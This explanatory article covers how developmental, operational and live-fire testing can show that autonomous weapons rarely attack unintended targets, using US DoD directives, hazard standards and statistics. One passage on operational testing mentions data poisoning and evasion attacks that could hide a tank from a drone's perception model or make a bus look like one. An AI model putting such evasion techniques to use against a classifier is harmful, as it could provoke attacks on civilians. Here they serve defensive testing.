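# How operational and live-fire testing can show that autonomous weapons rarely engage unintended targets

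## What an unintended engagement is and what testing is asked to show

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them without further action by an operator. Some have existed for decades, mainly to attack radars or shoot down incoming missiles. Newer designs use cameras and machine-learning software to find vehicles on the ground. No person checks each target before such a weapon fires, so the people who field it need some other reason to believe it will not attack unintended targets. Much of the evidence has to come from testing. Engineers, and later ordinary troops, put the weapon among targets and non-targets (the people, vehicles and objects it must not attack) in conditions as close to combat as they can arrange, and record what it attacks.

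The military term for attacking an unintended target is *unintended engagement*. Adm. Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a special forces conference in Tampa that he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. But he said people would have to be confident that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

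The most detailed public rules are American. The Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) first issued them as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, and replaced that text in January 2023 with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). In June 2026, President Trump used the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to order another update within 90 days, so the 2023 definitions may change.

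### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for engagement, and engaging it means using force against it. Operators of the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, choose where to send it, and the drone then finds and destroys enemy radars. The Harpy arguably meets the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

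An operator-supervised weapon is autonomous too, but its operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), written by the leader of the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 directive, gives the example of the Aegis combat system, which defends US Navy ships against aircraft and missiles. Supervision helps only if the operator has time to notice a mistake and react, and against a fast missile that may be a few seconds. Testers therefore still need to know how often the weapon selects the wrong target when no one intervenes.

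A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has already selected. With early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small American attack drone, an operator flew the drone, picked the target and gave up control only for the final dive. The drone could keep pursuing that target if the data link dropped. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if troops follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. These procedures provide part of the protection against unintended engagements, which a test of the seeker alone would not measure.

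Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend as much on how an army uses it as on what it can do. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort, which amounts to semi-autonomous use. Test results from one mode are weak evidence about the other. If an operator vetoed every bad shot during a trial, the number of bad shots fired is little guide to what the same drone would have done unsupervised, unless the testers also logged the targets it proposed.

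### A drone that searches for armoured vehicles

To see how these definitions apply, suppose an army has an armed drone for finding enemy armoured vehicles. A commander sets a search area and a time limit. The drone flies there, classifies each vehicle its sensors detect, and attacks those it classifies as enemy armour. Nobody approves the individual attacks. The drone must not attack the civilian trucks that use the roads in the area or the friendly vehicles, some of them armoured, that may pass through it.

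The example drone is autonomous under the 2023 text, even though the commander selected "armoured vehicles in this area" as the target. The text newly defines a *specific target group* as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. The definition excludes general classes of targets and specific types, such as one model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision. Just Security treats the point as less settled, inferring from the repeated word "particular" that "any armored vehicle" might be too broad, but the definition's second sentence explicitly excludes general classes.

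Just Security describes a harder case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition doesn't make clear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. For a tester, the label matters less than the task, which is now harder because telling tanks from everything else parked under the trees is more difficult than recognising one column of tanks in the open. An army that expects to use its drones this way needs the same evidence it would demand for an autonomous weapon.

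### Failure and unintended engagement

The Department of Defense defines *failure* broadly, as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability of the system to perform as its users intended or its designers planned. The glossary's list of possible causes, which is explicitly not complete, includes human error, faulty interaction between operator and machine, malfunctions, coding errors and degraded communications. The enemy may also cause a failure by breaking into the weapon's software or supply chain, jamming its signals, feeding it false ones (spoofing), setting out decoys or using other countermeasures. The list also includes any situation on the battlefield that nobody anticipated.

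Because the directive's definition is this broad, a trial with a perfect crew and a passive enemy would leave out many of the causes it lists. If the enemy sends the drone false satellite-navigation signals, and the drone attacks a vehicle outside the search area that its position data place inside, this is a failure of the weapon system under the directive. The developer cannot set it aside as enemy action. It is also a failure if a soldier misreads the screen and draws the search area over the wrong valley.

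An *unintended engagement*, in the 2023 wording, is "the use of force against persons or objects" that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers unacceptable collateral damage, meaning damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The standard is what people intended, which is richer than a category of object. The example drone could produce an unintended engagement in several ways:

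- It attacks a civilian truck that its software has classified as an armoured vehicle.
- It correctly classifies a vehicle as armoured, but the vehicle is friendly.
- It attacks an enemy armoured ambulance, which is an armoured vehicle but has legal protection.
- It attacks the right tank while a crowd of civilians is standing next to it.

Only the first of these is plainly an error of recognition. The last two can happen when the software works to specification, if the specification did not mention ambulances or bystanders. Testers therefore need a statement of what the commander intended before they can score any trial, and it must be precise enough that two observers would agree on whether an attack was a mistake.

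### How the 2023 text changed the definition

In 2012, the Department of Defense defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage to" people or things that the weapon's operators had not meant to attack. A later revision replaced "resulting in damage to" with "against" and included commanders' intentions as well as operators'.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected to the first change. It read the old policy as covering any unintended harm, and said the new one seems to cover only force aimed at the wrong target. Under that reading, the department would try to avoid weapons that target civilians but would take no steps against weapons that harm civilians by damaging civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official told a briefing for civil society groups that the change was instead meant to broaden the term to include anything the weapon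 targeted that it was not supposed to.

The criticism is weaker than it looks, because Human Rights Watch quotes both definitions only up to the collateral-damage clause, which appears in both the 2012 and 2023 texts. If the drone hits its tank and the blast also wrecks a pumping station, the strike is still an unintended engagement under the new wording, provided the damage exceeds what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit. The revision may have dropped smaller damage to things nobody was aiming at, but even that is doubtful, because the phrase "unacceptable levels" would have been unnecessary if the old definition had covered all incidental damage. Part of the criticism still holds, since later, indirect harm, such as that from a week without clean water, now counts only if someone includes it when judging whether the collateral damage was acceptable.

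The new wording has some advantages, at least for testing. Under the 2012 text, firing at a school bus arguably did not count as an unintended engagement if the drone missed or the warhead failed to explode, because no damage resulted. Both cases count under the 2023 text, which treats the use of force against the wrong object as the error. Testers most need to count that error, because whether the munition then hits depends on aim and luck. The new wording also better suits trials in which the weapon selects a target but releases nothing, since testers can record that the drone would have attacked a truck even though the truck was not damaged.

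Adding commanders to the definition also helps, because an operator may intend an attack that the commander did not, for example by deliberately sending the drone into an area the commander had ruled out.

### "Acceptable levels" and "sufficient confidence"

The 2023 directive adds a sentence to the 2012 version that defines what it means to minimise failure. It means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not driving the risk as low as possible by never engaging anything. Scharre summarises the effect as "Zero failures is not expected."

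Any weapon that has to tell targets from non-targets involves a trade-off between missing targets and attacking non-targets. Suppose a drone's software scores each vehicle on how closely it resembles enemy armour, and the drone attacks when the score passes a threshold. With invented numbers, at one threshold it might attack 95 of every 100 enemy armoured vehicles it encounters and 1 civilian truck in 1,000. At a stricter threshold it might attack 60 of the 100 and 1 truck in 10,000. Which threshold is acceptable depends on what the 35 additional missed vehicles would go on to do, and to whom, and no test can settle that. Testing can measure both error rates. The rate of attacks on trucks means little without the rate of attacks on armoured vehicles, because a drone that never fired would never attack a truck.

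Human Rights Watch argues that weapons that operate without meaningful human control, or that target people, should be banned, and that never engaging may be the right outcome for them. Better test data would not resolve this objection, because it concerns whether any error rate could be acceptable.

The department changed its requirement for how sure it must be that the rate is acceptable between 2012 and 2023. The 2012 directive said that testing, together with training, doctrine and operating procedures, "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated against an adaptive enemy and are robust enough to minimise failures. The 2023 directive says the same measures "will provide sufficient confidence" of this. Scharre calls the new phrase a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch, which makes the same complaint, points out that "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the new directive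 and nowhere in the old one. The new wording is softer, but it is also more realistic, since no finite number of trials can ensure that a weapon will never attack the wrong thing, and trials can only provide strong evidence against a high error rate.

The weakness of the phrase is that the Department of Defense does not state what probability of an unintended engagement is acceptable, or how much confidence is sufficient. It ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences, so a drone with a large warhead over a town should face a stricter test than one with a small warhead over open desert. It also makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities, among them establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Scharre expected this to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon has to be, but the directive does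 not include the thresholds.

The directive also doesn't specify the unit for counting unintended engagements, and the rate depends on that choice. If the drone wrongly attacks 1 in every 1,000 trucks it encounters and passes 50 on a typical flight, the probability of at least one wrongful attack per flight is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%, assuming the chance is the same and independent for each truck. Testers call each occasion on which an unintended engagement could occur an *exposure*, and "rarely" has no clear meaning without knowing how many exposures a mission contains.

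### Which kinds of testing bear on unintended engagements

Engineers do developmental testing while they are still designing the weapon, to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. For the example drone, they would run recorded images of trucks and tanks through the software, check that the drone stops attacking at the edge of its search area, and fly it over parked vehicles in known positions. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees this testing for autonomous weapons to assess the risk of failures.

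Operational testing comes later and checks whether the weapon works in its intended use. Soldiers with ordinary training operate it in realistic conditions against people playing the enemy. They plan the drone's mission themselves, under time pressure. The opposing side hides its vehicles under nets, sets out decoys and jams the link, while civilian-looking traffic moves through the area. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an official independent of the weapon programmes, evaluates whether the weapons under the office's oversight have met the standard. Both kinds of testing are directly relevant to unintended engagements, and the Department of Defense requires both for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whichever purchasing route the programme takes.

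The phrase "live fire" causes confusion because it has two senses. In the everyday sense, a live firing is any trial in which the weapon releases a real munition, and it can be part of developmental or operational testing. A live firing can show that the munition goes where the drone aimed it and that the damage stays within the expected radius. It is less useful for learning whether the drone would select a truck, because the drone selects its target before it releases the munition. Testers can observe target selection in a dry run, where the drone decides whether to engage but releases nothing. With no explosives on board, they can use far more vehicles and put people in them.

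*Live fire test and evaluation*, by contrast, is a narrower programme that US law requires for major weapons. Testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to learn whether it and its crew would survive an attack, or fire a munition at a realistic target to learn how lethal the munition is. The "live fire test plans" that DOT&E approves under the directive are plans for these tests. The drone could pass all of them and still attack every truck it came across. For unintended engagements, the programme is mainly useful for its data on blast and fragments, which planners can use to estimate how much a strike on the right tank would damage whatever is beside it.

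## How a test programme runs, from hazard analysis to live firing

A test programme for an autonomous weapon begins with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong. The team then writes down where the weapon will operate and what will count as a failure, and tries the weapon's recognition software on stored images. Next, the team flies the weapon without explosives, then fires it with real munitions. Finally, ordinary troops use the weapon in exercises against a simulated enemy.

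In practice, testers move back and forth between these stages. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which gives government testers non-binding advice, recommends starting with single components, such as target detection and the camera that feeds it, and working up to the whole weapon. If a realistic test contradicts a cheaper one, the cheaper test usually relied on flawed assumptions, so the testers correct them and run it again. If the example drone mistakes a fuel tanker for a tank during a flight test, its engineers go back to the stored images to find out why the earlier test missed the problem.

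### Hazard analysis

The US armed forces share a method for listing hazards, the military standard *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury or damage. Engineers identify hazards from the design, the planned use and the accident records of similar weapons. For the drone, their list might include a classifier that labels a civilian truck as an armoured vehicle, a position error that takes the drone outside its search area, and a lost radio link that stops an abort command from arriving.

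Each hazard gets a severity category. *Catastrophic* covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of at least $10 million. *Critical* covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. *Marginal* covers an injury that causes at least one lost working day, moderate environmental damage or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything smaller is *negligible*. A single death is enough for the highest category, so an attack that kills one truck driver gets the same rating as an attack on a full bus.

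Each hazard also gets a probability level, and the two together give a risk level. For a mishap that could kill someone, the combinations are:

| Probability level | Example band | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | from 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | from 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | from 1 in 1,000,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
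| Improbable | less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium |
| Eliminated | cannot happen | None |

The numerical bands come from an appendix that is only guidance, but a programme must document whatever numbers it uses. A lethal hazard never falls below Medium unless the designers remove it altogether, and training, doctrine and warnings do not count as removing it. The Remote band is wide enough to include both a drone that attacks 1 truck in 2,000 and one that attacks 1 in 900,000.

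The result also depends on the unit of exposure the programme chooses, such as a firing, a flight hour or a weapon lifetime. Suppose the drone wrongly attacks 1 truck in 2,000. Measured per truck, the hazard is Remote and the risk is Serious. If the same drone passes 50 trucks on a flight, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.9995^50, or about 2.5%, so measured per flight the hazard is Probable and the risk is High. To make the hazard Improbable per flight, the developers would have to get the error rate below about 1 truck in 50 million.

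The standard also ranks ways to reduce a risk, from most to least preferred: designing the hazard out, changing the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, adding safety features, adding warning devices, and using procedures and training. A programme should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for hazards that could kill or seriously injure. Advising commanders to avoid busy roads is therefore the weakest remedy for the truck hazard. Requiring both a camera and a heat sensor to identify armour before the drone attacks would be stronger.

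This step produces a log that lists the hazards, the risk before and after each remedy, and the evidence that the remedy works. Many of the aims of later tests come from this log. Its main weakness is that it can only contain hazards that someone thought of. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that proving safety means proving that hazards do not exist. One method it suggests is system-theoretic process analysis, in which engineers also look for commands that would be unsafe even if every component worked, such as an order to attack the correct tank while it is beside a crowd.

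Another weakness is that the standard defines a mishap by the harm it causes, so if a weapon attacks a school bus and misses, that may not count as a mishap, even though it is an unintended engagement. The team should therefore list the decision to attack as a separate hazardous event.

The standard first addressed civilian harm explicitly in September 2023, in an amendment called Change 1. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces this addition to a Pentagon action plan that called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a munition after launch or adjust its explosive yield. The amendment defines civilian harm and includes requirements for reducing it among the examples of requirements that a programme must identify. Hales lists no changes to the severity and probability tables.

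The amended standard was still in use in 2026. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement issued in May, refers to 882E, and GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists the amended text as current. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, but that a new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended one and a standardisation council approved it.

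### How control by software changes the rigour required

Engineers can use the record of similar valves to estimate how often a valve will stick. They have no comparable record for software, because most of it is specific to one application. *MIL-STD-882E* therefore adds a separate assessment for software, based on how severe the mishap could be and how much control the software has over the hardware.

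The highest control category, *autonomous*, applies when no person or other system could detect a problem and intervene in time. In the next category, *semi-autonomous*, an operator or an independent safety mechanism has time to step in. (Directive 3000.09 uses these terms differently, so an operator-supervised drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive, but its targeting software could be semi-autonomous under the standard.) Software falls one category lower if an operator has to complete each command and there are redundant, independent safeguards. The two lowest categories cover software that only informs an operator and software that has no bearing on safety.

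For a hazard that could kill, the top two categories both require engineers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to test safety in depth, so giving the drone a supervisor doesn't reduce the work. Requiring an operator to complete each attack, with the redundant safeguards in place, removes only the code analysis. If a programme skips required work in the top category, its manager must either fund that work or record a High risk and prepare a formal request for someone to accept it.

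Code analysis is useful for the rule that keeps the drone inside the search area, because an engineer can read and check it. It is much less useful for the perception model, the machine-learning software that labels vehicles in camera images. The model's behaviour depends on a very large number of values learned from training images, and reading the code that combines them reveals little about whether it will mistake a cement mixer for a tank. Most of the evidence about the example's most important hazard therefore has to come from the tests.

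### Writing down the operating envelope and what counts as a failure

The testers next need to know what the drone is for. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends that requirements state which decisions the weapon must make, what information it needs, in what conditions it must make them, and how to judge them. The guidebook warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad or too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or impossible to test.

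A requirement such as "The drone shall distinguish military from civilian vehicles" is untestable. A usable operating envelope would name the tank models that are targets and the vehicles that are not, including tractors, buses, friendly armour and armoured ambulances. It would also specify the terrain, the seasons, the altitude, the minimum visibility and the strength of jamming the drone should withstand. Even a modest list of vehicles and conditions produces far more combinations than anyone could test in flight, so the team has to choose which ones to fly.

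The team also writes a scoring sheet before the first trial. For the drone, it might specify that:

- an attack begins when the software commits to a dive, whether or not a munition hits anything;
- an attack on the right tank is a failure if a civilian is within a stated distance of it;
- an attack outside the search area is a failure, whatever the drone believed about its position;
- a truck counts as one exposure if it was in the camera's view, within detection range, for at least two seconds.

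The last rule can greatly change the measured error rate. If scorers count every video frame as an exposure, a truck that stays in view for a minute adds many hundreds of successes, and the error rate looks tiny. If they count each truck once per flight, the rate is useful to a commander. The sheet has to be written before the results are in, because after that everyone involved has a reason to prefer one way of counting to another.

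This step fails if the troops later use the weapon for something else. The guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which aircrews adapted to hit moving vehicles. Those crews could judge whether the new technique was working. If a commander sends the drone to hunt armour in a city when its envelope covers only farmland, the test record provides little evidence of what it will do there.

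### Testing the perception model on withheld data

For operational testing and for live fire test and evaluation, the main American procedures are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which DOT&E issued on 9 December 2024. Its rules on data affect development too, because testers can't reserve images for an independent test after the developers have trained on them. The manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

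- *Training data* teach the model. Testers may not use them to judge its operational performance.
- *Validation data* come from the same population as the training data. Developers use them to see how well the model is learning and to adjust the settings that control the learning.
- *Test data* measure the finished model's abilities and limits. They may come from that same population, and developers and testers share them so that both evaluate the model in the same way.
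- *Independent test data* have no example in common with the other three, and the developers never receive them. They must represent real operations, allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, and include unfamiliar examples as well as familiar ones. They can be real, synthetic or both.

Suppose the drone's developer trained the model on footage shot in summer at two American ranges, and took the validation and test images from the same flights. A score of 99% on the test images would show that the model can recognise other pictures of those ranges. The independent set might contain snow, tanks with improvised metal cages on top, tractors towing covered trailers, and images from a camera with mud on the lens. The model could do well on the developer's test images and badly on these.

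The test data must be kept secret because a developer who can see it can adjust the model until it passes, without making it better at recognising other vehicles. Under the manual, the programme manager and the test organisations set up a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test datasets, and the test organisations must withhold the independent data from the developer. Some information still leaks through the scores. If a developer resubmits the model ten times and learns the score each time, the tenth version is partly fitted to images the developer has never seen. The manual also calls for the independent set to grow over time, which helps limit this problem.

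The Department of Defense also requires the programme manager to give testers the training data, so that they can measure how much the test images differ from the training images and how closely they match the expected operating environment. The department's guidebook warns that vendors may call key data proprietary and refuse to share them, which is why the manual tells testers to get this access written into contracts.

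The test strategy must include accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct. Precision is the share of the objects the model classifies as targets that are real targets, and recall is the share of real targets that it identifies. In the earlier example, the drone attacked 95% of enemy armour and 1 truck in 1,000. At those rates, on a test set with 1,000 pictures of each, the model would identify 950 armoured vehicles and wrongly pick 1 truck, so its precision would be 99.9%.

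Now suppose several such drones search an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 5,000 trucks. On average they would attack 9.5 armoured vehicles and 5 trucks. Precision would drop to about 66%, with about a third of attacks on trucks, even though the model has not changed. Accuracy is even less helpful here, because a model that labelled every vehicle a truck would be right for 5,000 of the 5,010, or 99.8%. The numbers to carry forward are the error rate per truck and an estimate of how many trucks there will be.

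A test result also applies only to the trained model that was tested. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different models on different runs, and the manual tells testers to allow for this. Developers may also compress a model to fit the computer on a drone, which can change how it behaves. Testers should therefore run the independent images through the model on the drone's own hardware.

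The December 2024 manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, because test procedures for it are the most mature. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI", but the department says it will update the manual when procedures for those mature. The manual covers the drone's vehicle recogniser. If the drone learned by trial and error in a simulator when to break off an attack, the manual does not cover that part, because it is reinforcement learning. Nor does it cover a language model that turns a commander's written order into a search area and a target list.

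Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic developmental and operational tests of such a weapon, but the exclusion leaves testers without an agreed procedure for some of the parts whose behaviour is hardest to predict. The 2025 guidebook has a wider scope and discusses systems that keep learning after deployment, though following it is optional.

### Dry runs with instrumented targets and non-targets

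Stored images can't show how the drone's own movements affect what it sees. In flight, the drone may approach a truck from an awkward angle, lose it behind a barn and find it again with the sun shining into the camera. The guidebook describes live developmental testing as taking place on a closed course, where the testers plan and control everything the system meets.

For a dry run, the team replaces the warhead with ballast and sets out the vehicles. Some are targets, such as tanks borrowed from a training unit. Others are trucks, tractors and an armoured ambulance, and their drivers can stay in them as long as the drone keeps above a minimum height. Every vehicle carries a satellite-positioning recorder. The drone records what it detected, how it labelled each object, its estimated position and when it committed to an attack. Analysts then compare the two sets of records to see what the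 drone would have hit.

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to collect data on how a system perceives its surroundings, processes what it perceives and acts on it. For the drone, these data let testers distinguish errors that look the same from the ground. The drone may dive towards a truck because the perception model misclassified the truck as a tank, or because the model correctly detected a tank and the tracking software switched to the truck as the two vehicles passed each other. More training images might fix the first error but would not fix the second.

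Some drones may carry a separate monitor that blocks unsafe actions, which is called runtime assurance. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, if the monitor has been validated, weaker evidence is acceptable for the rest of the autonomy. This makes sense for the search area, since a simple independent device can check the drone's position and keep the warhead from arming outside the boundary. It is less convincing for telling trucks from tanks, because a monitor that uses the same camera has the same difficulty recognising them. In a dry run, the team can feed the drone false commands to attack trucks and see whether the monitor blocks them.

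Dry runs yield a lot of data per flight. This type of drone destroys itself in a real attack, but in a dry run it can climb and search again after its first decision. The later decisions are not quite like real ones, because the battery is lower and the software has already seen most of the vehicles, so scorers should mark them separately.

There are other ways for a dry run to mislead:

- If engineers wrote a special test mode that disables the weapon, the drone may not be running the software it would use in combat. It is safer to leave the software alone and cut the firing circuit.
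- If only the targets carry a visible recorder on the roof, the model may respond to the recorder.
- Flying past the same 12 trucks 500 times produces 6,000 exposures but only 12 different trucks, which matters for the statistics.
- The drone pulls out of its dive early, so the test leaves out the last seconds, when the vehicle fills the image and the drone might still break off or switch to something else.

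### Live firings and range safety

A live firing covers those last seconds and tests the links that a dry run deliberately disconnects, from the arming signal to the fuse. Beforehand, the team prepares a safety release covering the test's known hazards and precautions, and under 882E the appropriate authority must accept the known risks before people are exposed to them. Range staff tow out old tanks and perhaps a remotely driven truck, clear the area, arm the drone and launch it. High-speed cameras and instruments record where it strikes and how far the fragments travel. Each firing uses up a drone and yields only one attack, so a programme might fly hundreds of dry runs for every few dozen firings.

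Range safety staff assume the weapon will go wrong, so they draw an exclusion zone around everywhere it or its fragments could reach. A searching drone with 40 minutes of flight left at 100 km/h could travel about 67 km in any direction, so the full zone would cover roughly 14,000 square kilometres, about the area of Connecticut. Staff usually shrink the zone by fitting a termination system that lets a safety officer stop the engine or crash the drone. The system needs its own receiver and power supply because the drone's main computer may have failed.

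These measures are necessary, but they remove much of what the test was supposed to examine. There are no civilians, and none of the delivery vans, livestock, washing lines or burnt-out cars found in a real village. Often the only targets are a few rusting tanks in a cleared field. A drone that hits the tanks 30 times out of 30 has shown that it can attack armour when there is almost nothing else it could hit by mistake.

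Termination systems can obscure what the drone would have done. If the safety officer brings it down as it heads for the edge of the range, nobody learns whether it would have turned back. If the officer brings it down as it dives towards a remotely driven truck, the truck survives, and a careless scorer could record no unintended engagement. The fielded drone may not have a termination system, so the system's successes in testing should not count in the drone's favour.

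Testers can recover some of the realism they lose. Heated dummies can stand in for people, and remotely driven trucks can provide traffic. A smaller or inert warhead shrinks the danger area. Range computers can add simulated vehicles to what the live drone perceives. Under the Department of Defense manual, test strategies should use simulation for infrequent and dangerous conditions.

None of these tests puts an armed drone among people who don't know it is there, because no responsible range would allow that. The case for the weapon therefore depends on the assumption that the drone chooses targets the same way whether or not it is armed. The team can check this by flying the same scene twice, once with a warhead and once without, and comparing the drone's records up to the moment of release. If those records differ more than the records from two unarmed flights of the same scene, the unarmed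 flights are poor evidence of how the armed drone behaves.

### Operational testing by ordinary units

Before operational testing, most of the people flying the drone are specialists studying how it behaves. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers take over, usually in a wargame or training exercise. The Department of Defense guidebook describes these tests as the most accurate available, but also as expensive, slow and unable to cover many different circumstances.

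Most attacks in such an exercise must be simulated, because the enemy tanks have people in them. When the drone commits to an attack, a referee declares the vehicle destroyed. But real people operate the system, so a tired lieutenant may enter the wrong grid reference, or a crew may launch with last week's map of friendly positions.

The Department of Defense manual lists many things to evaluate about how people and machines work together. Some are general, such as which tasks the system and its users share, whether the controls are usable, whether the instructions are adequate, and whether the team is effective. Others are performance measures, including how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, how fast it responds, and how much work it can handle.

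Three items on the list relate most directly to unintended engagements: whether users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, even outside the conditions it was built for; whether there is confidence between user and system; and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm. The manual also mentions cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. It gives no pass marks or measurement methods, so each test team has to work these out.

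Testers could measure how well the crew predicts the drone's behaviour by pausing a mission at random moments and asking which vehicle it will attack next. They could measure the crew's reactions by secretly making the drone start tracking a civilian truck and seeing whether the crew aborts. Suppose they stage 40 such errors and the crews stop 31. If the unsupervised drone attacks 1 civilian truck in 2,000, supervision would reduce the rate to about 1 in 9,000. This estimate relies on two optimistic assumptions: that real errors are as easy to notice as staged ones, and that a crew six hours into a quiet shift is as alert as one that knows it is being tested.

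Operators' confidence is hard to score because more of it isn't always better. A crew that trusts the drone completely will not stop it when it makes a mistake. The guidebook uses the term "confidence calibration" to mean that operators' trust should match how reliable the system is in each situation. The testers could check this by comparing how often each crew expected the drone to be right in each kind of terrain with how often it was right.

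The simulated enemy should also attack the software. For AI-enabled systems, the manual extends live fire test and evaluation beyond blast and fragments to techniques such as data poisoning, which corrupts the data used to train or test a model, and evasion, which deceives a working model. An enemy could use evasion to hide a tank, or try to make a bus look like one to provoke an attack that discredits the army using the drone.

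### Scoring and reporting

After each trial, scorers go through the records with the sheet the team wrote at the start. The straightforward cases take little time. The others tend to be the ones that determine the error rate, and for many of them the right score depends on whether the question is about the software alone or the whole weapon with its crew. A reasonable set of rules for the drone would be:

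| What happened | Weapon with its crew | Selection software |
|---|---|---|
| It commits to attacking a truck in a dry run | Unintended engagement | Error |
| It fires at a truck and misses | Unintended engagement | Error |
| The operator aborts its attack on a truck | Prevented | Error |
| The operator aborts a correct attack | Missed target | Correct |
| The safety officer terminates a dive at a truck | Unintended engagement | Error |
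| A truck scores just below the attack threshold | No failure | Correct, but logged |
| It attacks the right tank because of a misleading cue | No failure | Correct, with a fault to investigate |

When an operator aborts an attack on an unintended target, the scorers need to record the result twice, once for the drone under supervision and once for the software alone. Counting the abort as a success is fair if the army will always use the drone under supervision, with a working link and enough time for the operator to react. If the link may fail, the software's own error rate applies. Because an abort ends the attack early, the scorers have to assume the drone would have completed it unless they can tell from the records that it was already turning away.

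People use "near miss" for two different events. If the system attacks a truck it should have left alone, the test counts as a full failure even when the munition lands beside the truck. Sometimes such a truck scores 0.88 when the attack threshold is 0.90. Counting that as a failure would overstate the error rate, but the score is still useful. If many of these trucks score between 0.85 and 0.90, slightly different light might push some of them above the threshold, so the report should show the distribution of scores.

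Right decisions made for the wrong reason are the hardest faults to catch, because they look like successes. Suppose the range staff warm old tanks with identical electric heaters, and the perception model has learned to rely on their heat pattern. The drone will perform very well on that range. Scorers should still count the attack as correct, since they can't change results whenever they dislike the explanation. But they should record the fault, put a heater in a truck, take one out of a tank, and fly again. Until then, the result is weak evidence of how the drone will treat tanks with running engines. Testers are most likely to find such a fault if they look for it after a run of successes, even though there is little pressure to investigate then.

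The programme also needs a rule for discarding trials. Sometimes a recorder fails or a vehicle breaks down in the wrong place, and the trial is invalid. But people may look harder for reasons to discard a bad result than a good one. If a programme runs 200 flights with 4 wrongful attacks, then discards 3 of those 4 flights for technical reasons, the apparent rate falls from 2% of flights to about 0.5%. One defence is to have people who haven't seen the outcome decide whether a trial was valid. The report should also list every discarded trial with the reason.

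The final report should give the exact software version, the number of exposures to each kind of non-target, the failures in each condition, and the conditions nobody tested. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to document unexpected outcomes and emergent behaviour (behaviour that nobody programmed and that arises from how the parts interact). Under 882E, the contractor analyses the incidents from each test and updates the hazard log. If the drone's engineers estimated that it would attack 1 truck in 100,000, and it attacks 3 of the first 5,000, they have to correct the estimate and find out what the earlier analysis missed.

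## How many trials without a failure show that failures are rare

Suppose the final report on the example drone lists 3,000 encounters with trucks and other non-targets, and no wrongful attacks. Estimating the error rate as 0 in 3,000 would be far too optimistic, because a drone that wrongly attacks in 1 of every 10,000 such encounters would produce the same clean record about three times in four. A clean record can only rule out error rates high enough to make such a record unlikely.

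### The bound from a clean record

If a drone wrongly attacks 1 truck in 100, and each encounter is independent of the others, its chance of leaving n trucks in a row alone is 0.99^n. For 50 trucks that chance is about 61%, so 50 encounters without a wrongful attack are very weak evidence against such a high error rate. For 299 trucks it drops just below 5%. If testers see 299 encounters without a wrongful attack, either the drone wrongly attacks fewer than 1 truck in 100 or they were lucky enough to get a result that had less than a 5% chance of happening.

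The same reasoning works for any error rate p. The *upper confidence bound* at 95% is the value of p for which a clean record has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is roughly p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

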